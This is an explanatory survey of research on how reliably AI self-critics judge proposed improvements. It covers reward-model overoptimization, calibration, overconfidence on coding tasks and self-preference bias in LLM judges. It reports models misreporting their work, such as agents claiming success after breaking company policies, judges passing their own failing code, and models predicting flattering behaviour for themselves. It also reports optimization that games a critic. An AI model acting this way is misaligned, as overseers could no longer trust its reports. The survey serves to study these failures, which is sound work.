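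Averaging repeated scores from a language model doesn't work as well. Suppose half the variance of the critic's error is random and changes with each reading, while the other half is a fixed misjudgment of that particular edit, perhaps caused by a bias toward long instructions. With one reading, the winner's expected effect is still −0.2. Averaging unlimited readings raises it to only +0.1, compared with +0.9 if all the error were random.

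The problem gets worse if the proposer shares the critic's bias toward long instructions, because then all 20 edits will be long. If the critic overrates each of them by two points, the ranking doesn't change, but the winner now appears to score +5.2. If the critic estimates μ from its own grades, it gets +1 instead of −1, and careful shrinkage then gives an expected effect of +1.8 for an edit whose true expected effect is still −0.2. The critic's grades don't reveal this mistake, so the system needs an outside reference to find it.

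Adding critics helps to the extent that their errors differ. If each critic's error has variance *v* and any two critics' errors have correlation *r*, the average of *M* critics has error variance

*v* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*],

which never falls below *rv*. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the estimated correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 on a mathematics benchmark and a programming-contest benchmark. Those figures concern solving problems, and grading errors may be more or less alike. At 0.67, though, an unlimited panel of critics would be worth one and a half independent ones.

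Even so, a panel of different models can beat a single critic. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared several ways of choosing among the same 12 answers to each question, all written by one strong model. The panel chose better than a single-model verifier on all seven benchmarks, although the difference on one small benchmark could have been chance. The single verifier did worse than a majority vote among the 12 answers on five of the seven.

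Random errors also do more damage than they may seem to when a system picks one winner from many candidates. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 answers from a small model for each school mathematics question, then used verifiers of different quality to choose one answer.

| How the answer was chosen | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
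| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

If only one of 32 answers to a hard question is right, a verifier that is wrong 10% of the time will approve about three wrong answers. Picking at random from the approved answers then finds the right one only about 27% of the time. If the verifier's errors are random and independent on each run, running it several times and taking the majority verdict would average them out. Repetition wouldn't help with the format checker, because it would return the same useless verdict every time.

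### Optimizing against the critic

In the examples so far, the proposer writes all the candidates before the critic grades any of them. Many loops also train the model on the grades or show them to the proposer, which then writes new candidates to score higher. The candidates then drift towards whatever the critic overrates.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 family. A reward model is a critic trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller critics with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against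 the smaller critics and tracked how the large model scored them.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-*n* samples *n* answers and keeps the one the critic likes best, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to raise the critic's score. In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell, even as the critic's score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n*, the true gain followed

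*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

which peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula was *d*(α − β log *d*). Larger critics, and critics with more training data, allowed more optimization before the decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the decline happened because the critics failed on answers unlike any in their training data. Bell-curve noise can't explain it, because under the shrinkage formula above, which they also derive, a higher score always means a higher expected effect, even when the score overstates that effect. For example, a critic might learn that longer answers are better from data where that was true, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This can also happen under best-of-*n*, because a large enough sample includes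 very strange answers. So choosing from a fixed list is safer only while the list is short or ordinary enough for its entries to resemble the critic's training data.

Retraining the critic during optimization should help. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the optimization into *k* equal stretches, with a new critic for each, gives an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test. The new critics would not reduce the ordinary noise.

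Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and asked how much a critic's training data limits the gain. In their theoretical model, the gain is at most

*s* × √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *s* is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. The measured peaks fitted the square root of log *M* well, though for the smallest critic log *M* itself fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is close to the example of the 20 edits. They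 selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a model on the critic's scores, so their experiments say little about a proposer that learns.

An imperfect critic can still be good enough to train a model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems reached a peak score of 0.871 on real tests when a 30-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards. It reached 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with correct rewards. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the gaps could be partly due to chance.

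A better proposer can make a critic less reliable even if it isn't optimized for the critic's approval. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that fixed sets of programming tests passed a larger share of the incorrect programs written by stronger models than of those written by weaker ones. Presumably, stronger models make subtler mistakes. The paper recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes, which in a self-improving system could mean after every accepted update.

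### The generation-verification gap

Self-improvement without outside help depends on a model being able to pick out its better answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurable quantity. Let *f* be the model that generates answers, *g* the model that grades them, and *J* the average true score. The generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*'s grades) − *J*(*f*).

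The simplest reweighting keeps only answers above some grade. If 60% of a model's answers are right before filtering and 66% afterwards, the gap is 6 percentage points. The relative gap divides each question's improvement by the largest improvement possible, so if those figures were for a single question, its relative gap would be 6/40, or 15%.

In their experiments, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families each wrote 128 answers per question and graded each answer once. On mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all grading methods, even though they got some answers right. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model. When one model graded another, a stronger grader widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because the generator's errors were harder to spot.

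Filtering answers by the model's own grades barely helped on trivia. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check its answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, which is more surprising because a finished grid is easy to check in principle. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 9% correct to 26%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

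When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers to school mathematics questions, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to recognize correct answers that they rarely produced.

Some of a model's grading errors cancel out, though. The largest Qwen-2 gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three grading methods alone, and 3.65 when an answer had to pass all three. So a model's errors in grading itself depend partly on how it is asked to grade, and varying the prompt helps somewhat.

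A positive gap shows that filtering beats taking an average answer, which is too low a standard for accepting changes. The 72%-accurate critic described earlier raises the share of helpful changes from 20% to 40%, a gap of 20 points, but following its advice still does more harm than good. The gap also doesn't measure calibration. The most common grade the models gave their own answers was 10 out of 10.

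Later work complicates the result on trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognize a fact before they could state it. The gap usually closed with more training on the same facts, and reopened when the models trained on unrelated ones. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

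This is consistent with the results of Song and colleagues, whose models graded their own answers. In the basketball test, the researchers, not the model, supplied the wrong scores. A model has already rated its own wrong answers as plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject, and those are the answers a self-critic has to grade.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced facts that the models had learned. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old one and the new one. A critic that does this could approve an edit that restores outdated information. The training data did not include any statement that the old answer was wrong, so adding explicit corrections might prevent this.

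### A condition on noise

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives an inequality for how much noise a self-improving system can tolerate when it changes its weights in small steps. Let *g*\* be the gradient of true performance, the direction in which it rises fastest. The system moves a distance set by the step size η along an estimate

*ĝ* = ρ*g*\* + generation noise + verification noise + *b*,

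where ρ measures how well the critic's preferences line up with true performance and *b* is a systematic bias. A step in roughly the right direction brings a gain proportional to η. Noise and overshooting bring a loss proportional to η², which is larger when performance curves sharply, and a constant *L* limits that curvature. If *b* is negligible, the gain exceeds the loss when

ρ > (η*L*/2) × (ρ² + *n*₁ + *n*₂),

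where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the variances of the generation and verification noise, each divided by the squared length of *g*\*.

When a model is only asked whether its own answer is correct, generation noise and verification noise are about equal, and the condition rarely holds at realistic step sizes. Chojecki calls this consequence the "Hallucination Barrier". The resulting advice is to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator. The inequality treats the two noises alike, so the reason to favor the verifier is practical. Verification noise is easier to reduce because tests and other outside checks are available.

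The barrier is weaker than its name suggests, because the paper also proves that a small enough step satisfies the condition for any positive ρ. With ρ = 1 and both noise ratios at 100, the largest safe step is about 200 times smaller than without noise. Progress would be slow, but the errors would average out over many steps. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it might still improve.

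The assumption about *b* matters much more. With the bias put back, the part of the expected change proportional to η becomes

η × (ρ|*g*\*|² + *g*\*·*b*).

If the bias points far enough away from real improvement to make the bracket negative, every step lowers performance on average, and smaller steps only slow the decline. Errors shared by the proposer and critic belong in *b*, so the theorem doesn't cover the main worry about self-critics. The barrier argument even takes ρ to be about 1 for a model judging itself, which assumes its judgment points toward real improvement.

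The proof also assumes that generation and verification noise are uncorrelated, which is doubtful when one model does both jobs. If the two were equal in size and perfectly correlated, their combined variance would be double what the proof assumes. A further theorem shows that *M* judges cut the verification noise by a factor of *M* if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the formula above shows how quickly adding judges stops helping.

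Finally, the inequality covers only small changes to weights. Rewriting a paragraph of a prompt or replacing a tool changes behaviour all at once, with no step size to reduce. The shrinkage formula is more useful for those edits because it uses only the record of how earlier edits turned out.

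## Tests of whether models know when their own work is right

A system with no record of past edits can still ask the model how likely its work is to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". For large models, these probabilities matched how often the answers were correct fairly well. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that self-evaluation improves with model size, but calibration gets worse on complex and unfamiliar tasks.

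Models did less well when they acted on their self-evaluations. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to review and revise their reasoning without outside feedback, and accuracy often fell. Accuracy falls when a model changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This can happen even if the model's stated probabilities are about right on average.

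*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) cites earlier work that found better calibration in larger models and those with longer pretraining, but worse calibration after extensive post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). However, training models to reason at length seems to have made them much better at catching their own mistakes as they write.

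### Errors that models fix only in someone else's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models that fail to correct an error are unable to recognize it. Tsui placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and either says the answer is 3 or asks only the question, in which case the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. In this example, the model corrects the user but finishes its own reply without correcting the error.

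The size of this "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (share of errors corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in the rate at which it recovers from errors when the same errors appear in its own reply instead of the user's message. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually find the error when prompted.

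Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five standard instruction datasets, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own reply 89.4% of the time with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off.

A self-critic would gain less from seeing its work as someone else's than the 64.5% figure suggests. When Tsui put errors that models had made and missed into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The planted-error test also changes the model's task along with the apparent author, since a model responds to a user's message but continues a half-written reply. Tests of self-attribution bias vary the author more directly.

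### Forecasting success on a coding task

A self-improving system usually has to judge more than a single answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

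For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files but couldn't run code or change anything. Before the attempt, it saw the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the log so far, and afterwards the finished patch. In one variant, the agent had instructions to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

This table gives the average estimate minus the true success rate, in percentage points:

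| When the critic gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attempt | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| Halfway through | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| Three quarters of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the attempt | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After, when told to find faults | +26 | +40 | +20 |

Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%. Claude's fell to 17% three quarters of the way through the attempt, but averaged 61% for the finished patches. The estimates may have risen because the later critic saw only a tidy patch, not the difficulties in producing it.

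These errors make the probability estimates less accurate than answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The critics that reviewed finished patches scored 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Telling them to find faults improved the scores to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, all still worse than 0.25.

A consistent overestimate would be easy to correct if the critics ranked the attempts well, but they mostly didn't. These are the AUROC figures, where 0.5 is chance:

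| When the critic gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Halfway through | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, when told to find faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

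All three models ranked attempts slightly better before seeing any work than after reading the finished patch. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the critic from how hard the task is. In one case where the patch failed, the critic had given a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After the attempt, a critic found the logic sound and gave 82%.

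The two tables also show that a critic's calibration can improve without the critic getting any better at predicting which attempts will succeed. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failing ones. Halfway through, Claude's average estimate was only ten points too high, but its ranking of attempts by likelihood of success was close to chance.

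When told to find faults, GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones, which is about the same as subtracting a constant. A critic that finds real faults should lower its estimates more for broken patches. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for broken ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, though these gaps could be due to chance. One of the clearer successes involved a one-line patch that added a field to a search. The ordinary critic gave it 85%, while the fault-finding critic detected that later code would still drop the field and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail.

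A fault-finding review costs $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, but it is probably worth the extra money if the system would otherwise use an ordinary review. Across the three models, 72% of the patches that failed were rated at least 70% likely to be correct in ordinary reviews, compared with 45% in fault-finding reviews. A system that accepts every patch rated 70% or higher would therefore still accept nearly half the bad patches with fault-finding reviews.

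The problem isn't just that models like their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, models also overestimated patches by other models.

### Do better models know better?

Models are also overconfident on shorter tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 small Python tasks. All were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable models made better forecasts only in the Claude family.

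They also ran an experiment that resembles an acceptance rule. A model received nine offers of work in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every offer would break even on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

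Some models learned from seeing their results. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the work. Its profits rose even though its AUROC did not, because its ranking was already better than chance and it only had to be more selective. GPT 4.1 was also shown its failures, but it barely changed how much work it accepted and made roughly zero profit. Including a record of outcomes in the prompt can therefore help, but models don't reliably use it.

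In a third experiment, on longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This seems to contradict the study by Kaddour and colleagues, in which confidence fell. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work how confident it was, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the log. An agent may find it harder to doubt a plan while carrying it out, but this explanation is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

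Reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. The reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested forecast no better than the others, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the reasoning setting had virtually no effect on how far agents overestimated their scores. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 process orders and staff requests in business software at their highest reasoning settings. The agents almost always reported success, even when they had broken the company's rules. Ivanov and colleagues note that the software returned an error for malformed code but gave no warning when an order violated a policy. An agent that edits its own prompt is in much the same position, since a bad instruction doesn't crash anything.

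Models from the second half of 2026 are far more capable but have similar trouble. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six of them on financial documents and charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% of the easy chart questions right. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was close to that, at 97.9%, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, at 89.3%. But it is easy for average confidence to match accuracy when nearly every answer is right. When the models had to find the answers in a large folder of documents, these two got 78% to 79% right, and Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

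Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder test. In August 2026 they asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then to try to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that had already been solved or had faulty statements, 87 remained. The model solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Its average forecast had been 61.7%.

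| Stated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's ratings ranked the problems much better than they predicted actual success rates, with an AUROC of 0.71 for the ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure ranking precisely, especially since some of the solved problems shared a proof strategy.

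The way the model chose its problems probably explains part of the overconfidence. It kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, so it was more likely to keep those whose difficulty it had underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it would also affect a self-improving system whose proposer submits only the edits it expects to help.

### What a model knows about itself in particular

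A self-critic could have one real advantage over other critics if it knew its own habits. For example, if a model knew that it tends to give in when users push back, it could judge which prompt edits would help. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six laboratories for this kind of knowledge, running three of the models both with and without reasoning.

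They used nine sets of behavioural tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, separately for each academic subject. The model then predicts its own rate for each subject, and the researchers compute the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Averaged over all the tests, the correlations were:

| Who answers, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
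| --- | --- |
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, but there is no sign that asking about the model itself helps. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Frontier models predicted themselves no better than smaller ones did, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

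Models gave more flattering predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The rates of harmful behaviour they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had seen the questions. They also predicted higher test scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the correlations.

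How much this matters depends on what the critic is judging. Models mostly find the same subjects hard on tests of factual knowledge, so a model has little to know about itself in particular. They differed much more in how they behaved as agents under company policies, so self-knowledge would be useful there. An easy precaution is to ask the critic whether an edit would help a capable AI agent, without telling it that it is that agent.

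Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A self-improving system that updates its weights would have the same problem after every accepted update.

### Recalibrating on known outcomes

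A common way to correct a critic's probabilities from a record of outcomes is Platt scaling, which replaces the stated probability *s* with

σ(*a* × log[*s*/(1 − *s*)] + *b*),

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The system chooses *a* and *b* to fit the known outcomes. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.6, for example, a stated 73% becomes 35%, and a stated 90% becomes about 65%.

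In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the average gap between GPT's stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for fault-finding. But they don't say whether they tested the correction on different tasks from the ones they fitted it on. A small gap also doesn't show that GPT could tell correct patches from incorrect ones, since a critic that answered 35% for every patch would have had no gap. GPT's AUROC was 0.58, only slightly better than chance (0.5).

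The method doesn't need much data. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, studied small open models answering mathematics questions, using the probabilities the models assigned to the words of their answers. Fifty labelled answers were often enough for a large improvement. Harder questions required fewer examples because they produced more of the confident mistakes needed to fit the correction.

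But a correction learned on one model or set of tasks can make calibration worse on another. When Ma and colleagues applied a correction learned on a Qwen model to a Llama model answering the same kind of questions, the calibration gap grew by 0.46 with one method and 0.66 with another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tried 448 transfers between tasks, using eight small models as critics. Platt scaling worsened the Brier score in 34% of transfers when they learned it on the old task, and in 12% when they fitted it to 16 labelled answers from the new one. For a simpler version with one adjustable number, the figures were 13% and 9%. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern, losing about as much from a borrowed correction as it gained from the 16 new labels.

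The 72%-accurate critic described earlier shows one reason for this. When 20% of proposals help, a good correction turns the critic's "accept" into a 0.40 probability that the change helps. If the easy improvements run out, only 10% of proposals might help. A critic that still accepts 80% of helpful changes and 30% of the others would then accept 80 helpful changes and 270 others out of 1,000 proposals. Only 23% of the accepted changes would help, but the old correction would still give each one a 40% chance of helping.

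A system that knew the new share of helpful proposals could work out the 23% itself, provided the critic's error rates had not changed. But when the task changes in practice, those rates seem to change too. Afrin and Shihab tried a method that estimates the new share from unlabelled answers, and on average it made the Brier score slightly worse than no correction. They also prove that, without assumptions about how the tasks differ, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples alone. So a self-improving system has to keep collecting new labels, for instance by running a random sample of the edits it would otherwise have judged by reading.

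The critics made all of these errors without anything optimizing against them. They either graded finished patches, answers and proofs or made forecasts before the work began, and no proposer learned from the grades. Error rates would therefore probably be higher in a self-improvement loop, where a correction would also go out of date faster.

Training a model to be calibrated may help its calibration carry over better to new tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics, and calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though unfamiliar tasks remained difficult. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small agent in a simulated household for confidence that matched the eventual outcome, and its calibration gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned to recognize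 which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is closer to the judgment required when an acceptance rule compares two versions of a system.

### A small model that reads the log

Improving a critic's ranking requires new information, because recalibration can't do it. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) gets some of this information from a second, much smaller model. This model reads the agent's log and calculates how unlikely each word is, separately for the agent's reasoning and its code. A simple statistical model then turns these measurements into a score for whether the next piece of code will run without an error.

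The small model had 4 billion parameters and the agent 480 billion. The researchers first trained the small model on the agent's past logs, so that its surprise would reflect what was unusual for that agent. On software tasks from a different benchmark, the score had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's own stated confidence. When they applied the small model to another agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the AUROC fell to 0.69. Training it on Claude's logs instead raised the AUROC to 0.76. These results come from single runs, and running without an error is a much lower standard than solving the task.

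Grotov and Malykh don't treat the score as a calibrated probability, and say a system would need to recalibrate it before using the number itself. They used it only to block code that scored below a cutoff and ask the agent to think again. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of code that failed to run dropped from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But it also solved fewer tasks, 44% instead of 49%. The filter blocked some code that would have worked, and the agent's second plan wasn't always better than its first.

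## Experiments that change who appears to have written the work

The critics that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated other models' patches as well as their own, so at least part of their overconfidence was not specific to their own work. A self-critic has a further problem if it grades its own edits more leniently than equally bad edits from other sources. This is hard to measure because a critic that prefers its own answers may be right. If a model writes the better answer 80% of the time, a perfect judge would choose that model's answers 80% of the time.

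The best-known early evidence of bias came from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in 2024. They had models judge news summaries and found that models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favoured them more. Later researchers looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse by some outside standard, so any vote for it was a mistake. Such mistakes aren't necessarily favouritism, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to grade it, and might vote for anyone's wrong answer.

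### A control group of other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control group to separate the two explanations. Take a maths problem that the judge got wrong. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own. They then swap in another model's wrong answer and record the probability that the judge votes for that. Self-preference is the difference:

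P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

A judge that guesses randomly will vote for the wrong answer half the time. Earlier designs would record this as a strong bias, but in this design the difference is zero.

The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured. The results varied a lot between judges:

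| Judge | Test | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 52.8% | +10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

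The last row comes from the rerun of the 2024 summary experiment. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

The 89.6% figure overstates how much the bias fell for some judges. It averages percentage reductions, and a judge that was harder on its own answers than on others' counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Those judges offset others that kept much of their bias, such as Qwen2.5 32B, which kept more than half of it on a test of following general instructions. The remaining bias also tended to be larger in larger models, which a self-improving system would probably use.

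The control is also imperfect because it matches answers that are both worse than the alternative, even if one is much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues also matched answers that were wrong in the same way, and got similar but noisier results.

### Newer judges that still favour their own work

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether precise grading criteria remove the bias. They took 177 programming problems and turned each hidden test into a yes-or-no question about whether the code would pass it. Twelve models wrote solutions, and each model judged all the solutions by reading them. Running the tests gave the correct answer to each question.

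The researchers counted how often a judge passed code on a test that the code had in fact failed:

| Judge | Its own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The bias barely affected its accuracy because its own failures were a very small share of the total, but those are the cases a self-critic has to catch. The ratio alone doesn't show how many of its own failures a judge misses. Gemma shows no bias, but it missed more of its own failures than GPT-5 did.

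A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak model's, which could explain GPT-5's ratio without any bias. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping solutions according to how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. In the group that was easiest to grade, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. They also ran comparisons limited to tests that both GPT-5 and one other capable model had failed. GPT-5 passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, though each comparison used fewer than 250 tests.

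The bias was much weaker when the same judges checked simple instructions, such as a ban on commas. The ratios for these checks ranged from about 1.0 to 1.5, and most were too uncertain to distinguish from 1. On that benchmark, the bias was considerably stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against a list. This is a reason to be cautious about acceptance rules that ask a critic whether the new version is better than the current one.

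Medical questions have no hidden tests to settle the matter. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

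The measure compares how a judge and outside judges rank the same answer, so writing well does not by itself make a model look biased. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places closer to the top than outside judges did. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this gap is mechanical, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, which lowers the average rank outside judges give those answers. If all eight judges did this equally, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

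Counting only how often a judge prefers its own answers would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but outside judges also ranked them first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its answers above only 18.8% of competing answers, but still placed them higher than outside judges did. The bias changed little when the grading criteria were removed, averaging 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. It was about half as large in a separate test with simulated patient consultations.

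### Whether the three studies conflict

These findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. Roytburg and colleagues showed that older measurements exaggerated self-preference, but still found a substantial amount in some judges. Pombal and colleagues also compared how each judge treated its own failures with how it treated other models' failures, and found large differences for some newer models and none for others. An average across judges is therefore a poor guide to how any particular self-critic behaves.

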